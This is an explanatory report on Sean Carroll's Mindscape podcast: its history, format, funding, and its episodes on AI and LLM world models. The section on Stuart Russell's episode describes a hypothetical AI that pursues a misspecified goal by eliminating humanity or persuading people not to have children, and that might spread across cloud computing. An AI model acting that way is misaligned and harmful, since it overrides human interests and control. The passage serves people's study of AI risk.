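# Sean Carroll's Mindscape podcast: its history, its format and its coverage of AI

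## How Mindscape began, how it works and who pays for it

*Sean Carroll's Mindscape* is a weekly podcast of long interviews, mostly with academics and writers, on whatever subjects interest its host. Carroll is a theoretical physicist who works on cosmology, the foundations of quantum mechanics and the arrow of time. He was a research professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) when he started the show in July 2018. He is now Homewood Professor of Natural Philosophy at Johns Hopkins University and, according to Penguin Random House's *Sean Carroll*, also holds a post at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems.

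After appearing on many podcasts, Carroll thought that having his own might be fun, he said in an interview with Caltech Magazine, *Sean Carroll Versus the “Science Silo”*. He first planned to talk by himself, but gave that up because he doubted he had enough interesting things to say regularly. Interviewing looked no more promising. He had interviewed people to collect their stories for *The Particle at the End of the Universe* (2012), his book on the hunt for the Higgs boson, and admitted in Physics Today's *Author Q&A* (2019) that he "was not very good at it".

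Writing *The Big Picture* (2016) changed his mind. For that book he questioned biologists, philosophers and Nobel laureates about their ideas instead of their lives, and he enjoyed it. He told Zierler (2021), in *Interview of Sean Carroll*, an oral history for the American Institute of Physics, that while writing a book he could ask the biologist Jack Szostak for an hour in his laboratory, but that he had no such excuse once the book was finished. The podcast gave him a new one. It also helped that his post at Caltech required no teaching, which left him time for podcasts and books.

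Carroll told Caltech Magazine that he uses his books, blog and podcast to advance understanding, his own included, and he does not think of the show mainly as outreach. He also told the magazine that he can't help breaking into interviews with a physicist's opinion, and he tells guests to expect give and take. So his views on a subject, including AI, turn up in his interviews as well as in his solo episodes.

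### The launch

Carroll released a short trailer, "episode zero", in audio and video on 2 July 2018. In the accompanying Mindscape welcome post, he said he planned to release an episode every two weeks or so, perhaps weekly if things went very well. Each would last about an hour, nearly all would be audio only, and there would be no advertisements at first. He described the podcast as a hobby that might have to give way to other work. Physics would come up, but much of the appeal for him was the chance to talk about other subjects, and he hoped to have historians, theologians, film-makers and musicians as guests.

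The first four interviews came out on consecutive days a week later. Carol Tavris talked about cognitive dissonance on 9 July, Carlo Rovelli about quantum mechanics on 10 July, Alice Dreger about sexuality, truth and justice on 11 July, and Anthony Pinn about humanism and theology on 12 July. Geoffrey West followed on 16 July. The archive lists a new episode every week from then up to Christmas, so the podcast never followed the fortnightly schedule. The first solo episode, number 9, was "Why Is There Something Rather than Nothing?", released on 13 August.

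More than eight years later, the show is still weekly. According to the current Mindscape archive, episode 375, with Karen Lutfey Spencer on dying and how to prepare for it, appeared on 23 November 2026.

### Interviews, solos and holiday messages

Most numbered episodes are interviews with a single guest. They have become slightly longer since 2018. *Sean Carroll's Mindscape*, an advertiser listing from Libsyn, which hosts the show, gives the average length as an hour to an hour and a half. Carroll adds a recorded introduction to each conversation. In 2019 he told Physics Today that recording the introduction and editing took him perhaps two hours in total.

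In the early days Carroll often took his equipment to the guest. The pandemic ended that, and in January 2021 he told Zierler that he expected to keep recording most interviews remotely. He still thought people talk better face to face, but remote recording was far less work and often sounded as good or better. He sent every guest a free microphone to keep the sound quality high.

Carroll chooses the guests himself. He started with a long list he wrote off the top of his head, then added people he followed on Twitter or whose work he had read. He wants guests who talk readily, because a brilliant person who gives three-word answers makes a poor episode. Authors with new books offer to come on, but in 2019 he said he usually turned them down. He may have become more willing since then, as a listener who sent a question to Mindscape's *AMA February 2026* (2026) remarked that he often invites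 people just as they are releasing a book.

He also aims for variety. He told Caltech Magazine that the job was like a chef's, and that he did not want two physicists in a row, or even two scientists if he could avoid it. Four consecutive episodes from August and September 2018 show the range: Megan Rosenbloom on the death positive movement, the astronomer Mike Brown on the demotion of Pluto, Wynton Marsalis on jazz and Neha Narula on cryptocurrency. He does not follow the rule about physicists strictly. In August 2026 he had two in a row, Vitor Cardoso on black holes followed by Jim Al-Khalili on time and cosmology.

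In a solo episode, Carroll speaks alone on one subject. Solos are numbered like other episodes but are rare. Carroll released one among the 27 numbered episodes of 2018 and three among the 37 released in 2026 by late November. The 2026 solos were all on physics, with one on quantum mechanics in May and two on vacuum energy and dark energy in June. He has also recorded solos on other subjects, including "AI Thinks Different", a 2023 episode on large language models.

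Carroll puts out an unnumbered holiday message each year, just before Christmas. The first came out on 24 December 2018. The 2025 message, "The Romance of the University", appeared on 22 December, and the interviews resumed on 5 January, according to Mindscape's *Podcast Archives*. Very occasionally he also releases an unnumbered bonus episode. The archives for 2025 include one from 12 February on cuts to American science funding.

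Every episode has its own web page with show notes, an audio player and, as Carroll promises in *About Mindscape*, a full transcript. The transcripts are free and make it easy to check what Carroll or a guest said about a subject in a given year. They do contain mistakes, so a strange phrase is worth checking against the audio. In the transcript of Mindscape's *AMA* (November 2020), Carroll appears to marvel that "immersion theories exist at all", when he was plainly talking about emergent theories, the subject of the question.

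### The monthly AMA

The other regular kind of episode is the AMA, short for "Ask Me Anything", in which Carroll answers questions from his supporters on Patreon, a website where people pay creators regularly in return for benefits. AMAs have no episode numbers.

At first only supporters could hear the AMA episodes. They then voted to let everybody listen, and by the time of Mindscape's May *AMA* (2020), Carroll was putting the audio on YouTube. He also wanted to add it to the podcast feed, which delivers episodes to subscribers automatically, but the extra episodes would have cost too much under his arrangement with the company that then hosted the show. Once he had resolved this, the AMA of 20 November 2020 became the first in the public feed, and he thanked supporters in its introduction for suggesting the change. Supporters kept the exclusive right to ask questions and heard the answers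 a week or two before everyone else.

Carroll said in November 2020 that he puts up a post on Patreon near the end of the month, and any supporter may reply with a question on physics or anything else. He then records himself reading out each question and answering it. The questions that November ranged from the Born rule in quantum mechanics to his eating habits.

At first Carroll tried to answer every question. The November 2020 list had more than a hundred, and the numbers kept growing. In Mindscape's *AMA* (2021) for February he warned that the format was becoming unwieldy, and in Mindscape's *AMA* (2021) for March he began choosing which questions to answer. He has said ever since, in much the same words, that he picks the ones he has something interesting to say about, and that this is no judgement on the questions themselves. He also groups related questions and answers them together.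 The February 2026 episode had about sixty questions, including a group of four about his interview with the philosopher Ned Block on consciousness.

The AMAs are good evidence of what Carroll thinks, but weaker evidence of what his listeners want to know, because the published list leaves out the questions he had nothing to say about. Nobody outside Patreon can see how many of those there were.

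Supporters have one way to improve their chances of getting an answer, which is to label a question a "priority question". The label was in use by Mindscape's June 2021 *AMA*, where a listener attached it to a question about photons. Listeners say each of them may use it once in a lifetime, apparently to make sure that a question is chosen. Some use it to ask about physics, while others ask about their own lives. In February 2026, a 52-year-old former businessman used his to ask whether he should go back to university for a doctorate in physics.

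A supporter named Siddhartha compiled a searchable document of every AMA question and answer up to that point, and Carroll announced it with Mindscape's March *AMA* (2023).

In 2020 Carroll released the AMAs in the middle of the month, outside the usual Monday series. By 2025 each AMA took the place of a numbered episode on a Monday. The archive lists 37 numbered episodes and ten AMAs for the 47 Mondays from 5 January to 23 November 2026. A year of *Mindscape* therefore now has about 40 numbered episodes rather than 52.

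### Money and hosts

Supporters and advertisers fund the show. In 2020 Carroll described the usual Patreon pledge as a dollar or two per episode. In return, supporters get episodes without advertisements and can ask questions for the AMA, benefits he called minor. Listeners can also make a one-time donation through PayPal, for which they get nothing tangible. Some have given separately to the Mindscape Big Picture Scholarship, which made its first awards to two students in early 2023.

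Advertising came later than the show itself, although Carroll had said from the start that he meant to earn money if things went well. "These microphones don't pay for themselves," he wrote in the Mindscape welcome post. The companies that sell the advertisements have changed along with the hosts. (A podcast host stores the audio files and passes them on to services such as Apple's and Google's.)

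*Mindscape* began on Libsyn, one of the older podcast hosting companies, and Carroll was still recommending Libsyn to Physics Today in March 2019. He seems to have joined Wondery, a podcast network, by that August, because a sponsored promotion on the site of another podcast company, Audioboom, sent listeners to a Wondery address (*Introducing Sean Carroll's Mindscape*, 2019). Wondery sold the advertisements and a company called ART19 hosted the files. Carroll's "About" page still describes this arrangement, but the page is out of date. He announced in the notes to the February 2026 AMA that the show had moved back to Libsyn.

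Libsyn announced in a press release that under the new contract it would be the podcast's exclusive host and exclusive seller of advertising. It offers advertisements that Carroll reads and others that software inserts into the audio, either in a chosen episode or across the whole catalogue. An old interview can therefore carry a new advertisement, so listeners cannot tell from the sponsor they hear today who was paying when Carroll recorded it.

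Libsyn tells potential advertisers that each episode gets 80,000 downloads and that 12 per cent of the show's reach comes from YouTube. It places 48 per cent of the audience in the United States, 9 per cent in the United Kingdom, 8 per cent in Canada and 5 per cent in Australia. These figures give only a rough idea of size, because Libsyn is selling the advertising and its listing is undated.

### Terms for the AI episodes

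A few terms come up constantly when Carroll and his guests discuss artificial intelligence (AI). A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values. Engineers first train it to predict the next piece of text, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with abilities as broad as a human being's, though when Carroll used the term in 2023 he also had human-like tendencies in mind. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The company OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most of the public to LLMs, on 30 November 2022, when *Mindscape* was in its fifth year. In Mindscape's *AMA* (2023) for February, a listener already called a question about ChatGPT "obligatory" and sent in a prompt that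 cast the chatbot as Carroll hosting an AMA.

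## How often AI was the subject, and the guests who discussed it from 2019 to 2023

Carroll released 375 numbered episodes between July 2018 and 23 November 2026, and 13 of them, about one in 29, were mainly about AI. The table counts an episode if its title or description is mainly about artificial intelligence or machine learning, including comparisons of machines with people. The years follow the release dates in Mindscape's archive.

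| Year | Numbered episodes | Mainly about AI | Which ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 (from July) | 27 | 0 | |
| 2019 | 50 | 2 | 30 Derek Leben; 68 Melanie Mitchell |
| 2020 | 50 | 1 | 94 Stuart Russell |
| 2021 | 50 | 0 | |
| 2022 | 43 | 1 | 184 Gary Marcus |
| 2023 | 39 | 3 | 230 Raphaël Millière; 248 Yejin Choi; 258 solo |
| 2024 | 40 | 2 | 272 Leslie Valiant; 280 François Chollet |
| 2025 | 39 | 3 | 301 Tina Eliassi-Rad; 308 Alison Gopnik; 336 Anil Ananthaswamy |
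| 2026 (to 23 November) | 37 | 1 | 363 Chandra Sripada |

The closest call among the 13 is Valiant's episode, which was about learning in people as well as in computers. Twenty more episodes came near the subject but were mainly about something else:

- Robots and automation: Kate Darling (46), John Danaher (97), Jason Torchinsky on self-driving cars (109)
- Consciousness and minds in general: Anil Seth (168), Peter Godfrey-Smith (249), Ricard Solé (260), Christof Koch (309), Ned Block (339), Tom Griffiths (343)
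- Data and online information: Zeynep Tufekci (141), Catherine D'Ignazio (156), Petter Törnberg (330), Andrew Guthrie Ferguson (347)
- Technology and the future of society: Martin Rees (86), Sherry Turkle (186), a solo episode (270), Daron Acemoglu (283)
- Other subjects: Grimes on music and digital personae (73), Judea Pearl on causation (196), Blaise Agüera y Arcas on self-replicating programs (286)

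A looser reading of the titles would add a few more, particularly on consciousness.

AI went from a rare subject on Mindscape to an occasional one after ChatGPT's release. Four of the 219 episodes released before ChatGPT were mainly about AI, or one in 55, compared with nine of the 156 since, or one in 17. The rate has roughly tripled, but that is still only one AI episode every five months or so. Including borderline cases, of which there were ten before ChatGPT and ten after, would reduce the increase to about twofold.

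The number of AI episodes has not kept rising either. More than eight months passed between Ananthaswamy's episode in November 2025 and Sripada's in August 2026, though AI was often in the news, probably in part because Carroll likes variety. The count also excludes discussions of AI in the AMAs and in interviews on other subjects, so it understates how much he has talked about it.

Of the twelve guests in the table, only Russell works mainly on keeping AI under human control. Leben, a philosopher who talked about ethics for robots, comes closest among the others. Two better-known figures in AI risk also appeared on the show but discussed other subjects. Carroll notes in *Max Tegmark on Reality, Simulation, and the Multiverse* that Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI and other technologies, but the episode is about the topics in its title. Nick Bostrom,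 author of *Superintelligence* (2014), came on in August 2020 to discuss whether we live in a simulation and how to reason from the fact that we exist.

### Common sense before ChatGPT

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist whose research includes analogical reasoning, and she was then at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute. In the October 2019 episode, *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*, she argued that AI had done very well in some narrow areas, such as recognising speech and faces, but was a long way from human-level intelligence. She said it lacked common sense, which covers things people learn so early that nobody bothers to say them, such as that tables are solid and that a tree won't walk across the street.

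Mitchell had written a book on the state of AI after a strange meeting at Google about five years earlier. Google's engineers had invited Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and her former doctoral supervisor, and he told them that AI terrified him. He mainly feared that shallow tricks would be enough to produce the things he most admired in people, such as Chopin's music, and was less afraid of machines taking over.

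Hofstadter had some evidence for this. David Cope, a composer and programmer, had written a program that imitated composers with fairly simple pattern matching. When Hofstadter tested music theorists and composers at the Eastman School of Music, they could not tell one of the program's pieces from real Chopin. Carroll asked whether Hofstadter was horrified by how easy the job was, and whether he would mind less if it were hard. Mitchell was wary of speaking for him, but her impression was "the harder it is, the better".

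The Google engineers thought human-level AI was getting close. Mitchell shared neither their optimism nor Hofstadter's terror, and she spent much of the interview's first part explaining what the technology does. She began with the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built in the 1950s as a rough imitation of a neuron. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and gives each one a weight. If the weighted total passes a threshold, the answer is yes. The weights start out random, and the learning algorithm adjusts them a little whenever the answer is wrong.

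Around 1970 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed mathematically that perceptrons could never learn many useful things, however much data they had. Perceptrons lacked a hidden layer, a layer of artificial neurons between the input and the output. A hidden layer can form an intermediate representation, such as a loop in a handwritten digit, which no single pixel contains. But nobody knew how to train one, because it was unclear which hidden neurons had caused a mistake. Backpropagation solved this by passing the error back from the output through the layers and correcting each weight for its share of it. Mitchell dated the method to the later 1970s and said that researchers still used it almost everywhere. A network is called "deep" only because it has several hidden layers.

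Carroll pressed Mitchell on how far to trust the experts. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had warned about superintelligent AI, and people who worked in the field tended to dismiss their warnings. Carroll did not find the dismissals "especially convincing", because researchers absorbed in daily difficulties can miss "something big going on". Mitchell replied that outsiders were strangely confident about a subject they had never worked in.

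In 2019 Carroll distrusted the extrapolation of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, as well as the experts' reassurances. Mitchell described Kurzweil's view that AI would match humans within ten years because progress was exponential. Carroll answered that almost nothing in nature is exponential, and that most curves that look exponential flatten off later.

The episode's description gives holding a conversation as an example of what AI still had trouble doing. Less than four years later, Carroll told Millière that ChatGPT sounded human and that its makers had "sort of nailed that problem". Kurzweil's ten years end in 2029, a date that looks much less outlandish now than it did in 2019.

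### Machines with the wrong objective

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig and co-founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. His episode, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, came out on 27 April 2020. He argued that engineers are making a mistake when they build a machine that is good at achieving objectives and then give it one, which is the usual way of building AI. He said this is safe only if people can state exactly what they want, and they can't.

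Carroll asked whether all intelligence comes down to pursuing a goal. Russell's answer drew on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which starts from rules about preferences that are hard to dispute. One rule is that preferences must not be circular. Suppose someone prefers sausage pizza to plain, pineapple to sausage, and plain to pineapple. If he started with a plain pizza, he would pay to swap it for sausage, pay again for pineapple, and pay a third time to get the plain one back. The theorem shows that anyone who obeys all the rules acts as if he were maximising a utility function, which gives each outcome a score for how good it is.

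The words "as if" matter because an action can be rational without any calculation. Russell gave the example of a person's eyelid closing when a finger comes near. He also said that neither people nor machines can be fully rational, because finding the best action in a complicated situation can take more computing than anyone could ever do.

An objective causes trouble when it leaves something out. A human driver knows that a passenger who asks for the airport does not mean "at all costs". Russell's main example was a machine whose only objective is to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. The simplest way is to get rid of the people who produce it. If the designers then forbid killing, the machine might spend decades on a social media campaign persuading people not to have children, and humanity would die out anyway.

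Carroll agreed that AI has no natural tendency to be good for people. Russell thought some commentators assumed it did, and he named Steven Pinker and Carroll's earlier guest Mitchell. Carroll kept pressing Russell on how the harm would happen, and asked whether listeners should picture a program, a robot, or something spread across the internet. Russell thought a system drawing on much of the world's cloud computing was far more likely than a single robot. He said it would not need arms or legs, since Hitler had changed the world with words.

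Russell then offered the fossil fuel industry as an existing example, saying that it pursues profit very capably, with people as replaceable parts, and does great damage that nobody manages to stop. Carroll objected that this was not superintelligence, because he took the word to mean something more human-like that "knows what it's doing and wants to do it". He tried once more, asking whether the AI might misdirect the food supply or meddle with social media. Russell said that for any scenario he described, someone would propose a rule against it, and a different scenario would happen instead.

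This answer is reasonable, though it will frustrate anyone who wants a specific prediction to test. The two men also meant different things by intelligence. Russell's argument requires only a machine that is very good at achieving the goals it is given, while Carroll was also looking for self-awareness and desire.

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. Instead they would infer what people want from how they behave, while remaining unsure that they had got it right. Aventine, introducing its own interview with Russell, described this as programming "a fundamental uncertainty" into machines. That uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask people before it acts, and to let them switch it off. But people often act against their own wishes, and Russell himself said that humans don't behave rationally, so the machine would have to tell a preference from a mistake.

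Russell did not think the danger was close. He said about half a dozen major breakthroughs stood between the AI of 2020 and human-level AI, and one of them was planning at many levels at once. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could look perhaps 50 moves ahead. If each move were a command to a muscle, 50 would cover about a tenth of a second, whereas someone who decides to do a doctorate is planning something like a trillion. Russell expected seriously risky AI towards the end of the century and said most researchers expected it around the middle, though both dates look late now.

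### The case for symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, was a guest in February 2022. His episode, "Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense", had almost the same title as Mitchell's and was the first on AI since Russell's, nearly 22 months earlier. Marcus argued that neural networks alone would not give machines a reliable understanding of the world, and that AI also needed symbols. Symbolic AI uses explicit facts and rules that a person can read, such as "all dogs are animals". A neural network has only its weights, which nobody can interpret individually.

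The dispute was old. Mitchell had told Carroll that Minsky and Papert saw neural networks as a competitor to their own symbolic approach. Russell had explained why the symbolic side lost ground. Researchers spent years trying to write common sense down in mathematical logic, but they failed even to describe making an omelette, because it is hard to define "not runny" but not overcooked in logic. Large collections of common-sense facts had not proved very useful in practice.

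But Russell was not satisfied with neural networks either. He said a network trained on millions of animal photographs could identify the animals but could not determine which of them would be able to pick up a suitcase. He did not think any machine-learning system of the time could. He added that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, expected deep learning to reach a limit, after which researchers would have to bring back logic and reasoning. Russell, who wrote the standard textbook, made these criticisms two years before Marcus made quite similar ones on the same podcast.

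In the short run, they were wrong about where the next advance would come from. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nine months after Marcus's episode, was a neural network trained on text. In *Raphaël Millière on How Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Millière told Carroll that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, dates from 2017, and that most of the breakthroughs since then had come from engineering and larger scale, not from better designs. Chatbots that accept images now easily handle questions like the one about the suitcase. Marcus's side of the argument still has some support, however, because today's chatbots often use symbolic software, for instance when they run a program to do a calculation.

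### The first interviews after ChatGPT

Millière, a philosopher and cognitive scientist then at Columbia University, was the first guest to discuss AI as the main subject after ChatGPT appeared. Carroll said he was "sort of rushing this conversation into production" because the subject was so timely. During the conversation, Millière mentioned a rumour that OpenAI would release its next model, GPT-4, that Thursday, and the model was out by the time Carroll recorded his introduction. The episode came out on 20 March 2023.

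ChatGPT wrote the episode's description, according to a bracketed note beneath it. The description is fluent and vague, with an invitation to "dive into the mind of artificial intelligence" but no mention of language models, the main topic Carroll wanted to discuss.

Millière explained in much more detail how a language model learns to predict text. After "Paris is the capital of", for example, the most likely next word is "France". If the model gets this wrong, backpropagation adjusts its weights so that it does better next time. The model actually predicts tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. "Freedom" might be split into "free" and "dom", which lets the model handle a new word that begins with "free".

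Developers turn such a model into a chatbot with a further stage of training. People rank several of its answers by how helpful, harmless and honest they are, and the developers train the model towards the kind of answer that people rank highly. Millière said this made the models less prone to "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talking without regard for whether what one says is true. But Carroll mentioned that a chatbot had recently got basic facts about his own life "hilariously wrong", though he thought more training might eventually fix such errors.

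Carroll asked how closely these networks resemble a brain, and Millière said not very closely. An artificial neuron only adds up weighted numbers, and it takes a fairly complex artificial network to imitate one biological neuron. The networks are also smaller than a human brain, which has around 100 trillion connections. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had 175 billion weights, and Google's PaLM had 540 billion.

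Carroll then turned to the question he most wanted answered, how seriously to take the idea that the models are intelligent or conscious. That morning he had argued with ChatGPT, which said it was not conscious, and he could not get it to say otherwise. He was torn, because a system that only predicts the next word does not sound conscious, but in conversation it seems to respond "in a self-aware kind of way".

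Millière had already given one reason not to put too much weight on the word "only". Nobody teaches a language model grammar, yet it is hard to make one produce an ungrammatical sentence, because it learns how sentences work by learning to predict words. A simple training task can therefore produce abilities that nobody put in by hand. This counts against dismissing the models as mere word-predictors, but a model could master grammar without being at all conscious.

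Yejin Choi, a computer scientist then at the University of Washington and the research institute AI2, brought the discussion back to common sense on 28 August 2023. According to Carroll's description, collected in *Explore every episode of the podcast Sean Carroll's Mindscape*, she asked whether LLMs have a common-sense picture of reality or "just string together words in convincing ways". He introduced her as a leader in working out in what sense AI is intelligent and why it could still be "shockingly stupid".

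This was Mitchell's subject again, but the evidence had become harder to interpret. In 2019 a machine's lack of common sense was easy to see, because it could barely keep up a conversation. An LLM is trained on text by people who have common sense, so it can often answer correctly whether or not it understands tables and trees. A correct answer to a familiar question is therefore weak evidence of understanding. Questions that are unlikely to be in the training data are a better test, and Carroll tried some of his own that November in the solo episode "AI Thinks Different".

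## What Carroll argued in his own solo episodes on AI

"AI Thinks Different", episode 258, came out on 27 November 2023. Carroll (2023) recorded it about a week after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two other people held the job within three days before Altman returned and most of the old board left. Carroll thought some board members might have worried that the company was moving too fast to be safe, but he stressed that this was speculation. A rumour also circulated that Q-Star, an unreleased OpenAI program, was close to AGI.

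A listener, Johan Falk, had recently asked in an AMA why AI experts disagree so widely about the risks. Carroll thought the experts understood AI well, but he disagreed with many of them about general intelligence. He had never built an LLM, but he spoke up because he thought the people leading the discussion knew more about computers than about what intelligence, thinking and values are, and that generalists could help. His rule is that anyone may have an opinion on anything, but should hold it only as firmly as their knowledge allows. He promised to change his mind if his critics agreed on why he was wrong.

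Carroll argued that LLMs do not model the world the way people do and that they have no feelings or motivations. He also argued that words like "intelligence" and "values" are misleading when applied to LLMs, and that it has turned out to be surprisingly easy to sound human without thinking like a human.

Carroll called the idea that AGI was close "completely wrong, extremely wrong, not just a little bit wrong". But he is a physicalist, so he thinks minds are entirely physical, and he saw no reason in principle why a computer couldn't do everything a human mind does. He also expected the LLMs of the time and their successors to have a large impact, somewhere between that of smartphones and that of electricity.

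### The test questions

Carroll used "a model of the world" to mean something inside the program that corresponds to how things really are. He suggested that it would include identifiable statements, such as that space has three dimensions. He thought LLMs have no such model, mainly because engineers train them to produce plausible text, not to represent the world. An LLM could still have developed one on its own, as the best way to predict text. Carroll said this would be "amazingly important and interesting", but he saw no reason to expect it and no evidence that it had happened.

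Plausible text can be false, as Carroll found when he asked ChatGPT for a syllabus for his course on philosophical naturalism. The first reading sounded perfect: an overview by the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in the *Oxford Companion to Naturalism*. Neither the overview nor the book exists. The syllabus was still useful because it reminded him of Nancy Cartwright's work on whether the laws of nature form a patchwork, which he added to the course.

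To test whether LLMs have a world model, Carroll looked for questions that an LLM would get wrong if it only combined words that usually occur together. LLMs generally give the right order for stacking a cup on a book on a table, but he did not count correct answers to such familiar questions as evidence of a world model.

Carroll asked ChatGPT whether he would hurt himself by picking up, with bare hands, a cast-iron skillet he had used yesterday to bake a pizza at 500 degrees Fahrenheit. ChatGPT warned him of severe burns. Carroll attributed the mistake to the word "yesterday" being buried among words that normally appear in warnings about hot pans.

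He also disguised a philosophical puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. In the original, a coin toss decides whether the experimenters wake a woman once or twice. They erase her memory between wakings, and she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. ChatGPT recognised the puzzle when he left out its name, but not when he changed the number of wakings and added quantum mechanics and transporter machines. Carroll was right to call this only a tiny amount of evidence, because failing to recognise a famous puzzle is partly a failure of memory.

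The next question was whether the product of two integers is more likely to be prime as the numbers get larger. GPT-4 answered that a prime was very unlikely and became even less likely with larger numbers. Carroll took this as proof that it had no idea what a prime is, because the product of two whole numbers greater than 1 is never prime. He admitted that his wording allowed 0 and 1, but he thought the loophole didn't matter. It matters a little, because the product of two numbers picked at random from 1 to 10 is prime 8 per cent of the time, always because one of them is 1. With numbers from 1 to 100, this falls to 0.5 per cent. So GPT-4's opening answer was defensible. Its mistake came later, when it correctly stated that the product of two integers greater than 1 cannot be prime but then concluded that such a product is "almost always" composite.

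Carroll's favourite example was about chess. He asked GPT-4 to imagine a board whose opposite edges are joined to form a torus, so that a piece that moves off one side comes back on the other. He then asked whether White or Black would generally win.

In chess, the two sides normally start at opposite ends of the board. On the torus those ends touch, so the kings start next to each other, and Carroll said that White captures Black's king on the first move. GPT-4 missed this. It called the idea a fascinating twist, discussed White's first-move advantage, the middle game and the lack of data, and concluded that White might keep some advantage but that much would depend on how well the players adapted. Carroll inferred that GPT-4 was only producing sentences that would be sensible about a similar game, without picturing the board or reasoning about it.

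GPT-4's answer was bad, because there is no middle game to discuss. But Carroll's own answer is also wrong under the ordinary rules, as a listener pointed out beneath the transcript. In chess, nobody captures a king. White's king starts in check from Black's queen, a bishop and a knight, and has no safe square, so White is in checkmate before moving and Black wins. Another listener thought the position was illegal, since both kings start in check.

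Carroll obviously has a model of a chessboard in his head, and he still got the answer wrong, so a strange error doesn't show that a system has no world model. The model may be incomplete, or it may go unused. Some people said they would have got the skillet question wrong too, and Carroll replied that GPT makes mistakes for reasons, not out of laziness. That is fair, but the reason could be a poor model rather than the lack of one.

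If wrong answers on Carroll's test are evidence against a world model, then right answers to the same questions are evidence for one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an LLM has a world model. They expect an LLM with one to answer a certain question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and an LLM without one 60 per cent of the time. A wrong answer should lower their estimate from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent, and a right answer should raise it to about 27 per cent.

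Current chatbots do better on some of these questions. Anthropic's Claude answers a version of the skillet question correctly, noting that a pan cools down within an hour or two. The question about primes is easy for today's leading models, which can do research-level mathematics. Even in 2023, when a listener asked specifically about integers greater than 1, GPT-4 answered that their product is never prime, although it confusingly added that the product was also "less likely" to be prime than the original numbers. The chess question is no longer a reliable test, because Carroll's transcript and the listeners' corrections have been online for years and newer models may have trained on them.

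Critics have found similar failures since then. Mind Matters (2025) published a conversation in which someone asked GPT-5 about tic-tac-toe on a board rotated by 90 degrees. GPT-5 correctly answered that the possible wins stay the same but added that players might misjudge edge and corner moves, although an empty board looks identical after the rotation. In *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026), a chatbot enthusiastically discussed a chess variant in which knights and bishops swap both places and moves. It did not recognise that this is ordinary chess with two pieces renamed. These are single conversations that sceptics chose to publish, so they show that such mistakes still happened but not how often.

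### What researchers found inside the models

Researchers can also look for a world model directly, by giving a neural network a task and checking whether they can read facts about the situation from the activity of its artificial neurons. Games are convenient because the true state of the board is known. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reviews several years of such experiments with Othello, including evidence that networks represent the board in a fairly simple way.

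Finding the board inside a network does not prove that the network uses it. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) tested this for chess. A language model trained only to predict the next token had formed an internal representation of the board and an estimate of the players' skill. The researchers then altered both inside the model. Changing the skill estimate made the model play better or worse, which shows that it was using the estimate.

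This is close to what Carroll had said would be remarkable. The model learned to represent a chessboard, without being programmed to, because that helped it predict text. But chess is much simpler and tidier than the world, as the researchers acknowledge, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot has a good model of kitchens.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) offers more direct evidence about ordinary objects. It reports that LLMs encode where objects are in space, the kind of knowledge that Carroll's example of the book, the cup and the table requires. It also argues on theoretical grounds that a system would need to model its environment to deal with it optimally. LLMs aren't optimal, so this argument doesn't guarantee that they have a world model, but it weakens Carroll's claim that there was no reason to expect one.

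Other work supports his doubts. *LLM world models are mental* (2025) tested LLMs with questions about pulley systems. Their answers were better than chance and partly fitted the idea that they were reasoning with an internal picture of the pulleys. But when shown the same system in mirror image, the LLMs often gave inconsistent answers. The paper also warns that answers alone can't settle whether an LLM has a world model, which applies equally to Carroll's questions.

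*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (January 2026) found that LLMs played decently in positions like those they had probably seen in training, but made more illegal moves in unfamiliar ones. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who really knows them should not break them more often in an unfamiliar one. The study makes roughly the point Carroll had been trying to make with the torus, using a much better test. Models have improved a lot since it came out.

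The dispute was still going on in April 2026. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, from that month, summarises evidence that LLMs represent game positions, geographical coordinates and some basic physics. (Max Tegmark, the earlier Mindscape guest, worked on the research about coordinates.) The paper also lists ways LLMs fail to keep track of a changing situation or to reason through several steps of cause and effect.

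Carroll sometimes said that LLMs do not model the world, and sometimes that they do not model it the way people do. The research is strong evidence against the first claim, at least if a model can be a pattern of activity rather than a set of statements. The second claim is still plausible. One listener complained that Carroll never made clear what counts as a world model, and that he was holding GPT-4 to a higher standard than a psychologist would hold a child.

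### Feelings, values and sounding human

Carroll bases his claim about feelings mainly on biology. Living things have to keep their internal state within certain limits (homeostasis). Hunger, pain, boredom and anxiety are signals that something is wrong and needs fixing. Drawing on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, Carroll said that evolution built these signals into human thought because they kept our ancestors alive. LLMs have nothing similar. ChatGPT does not get annoyed if he opens it and types nothing, whereas a class of students would if he stood in front of them in silence. It also doesn't mind if he stops mid-conversation and resumes the next day.

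Programming a chatbot to sound annoyed would not change this, he said, because the chatbot would only be imitating the feeling. Engineers could in principle give AIs bodies, let them compete and die, and let the survivors have descendants, but he pointed out that they were not building LLMs that way.

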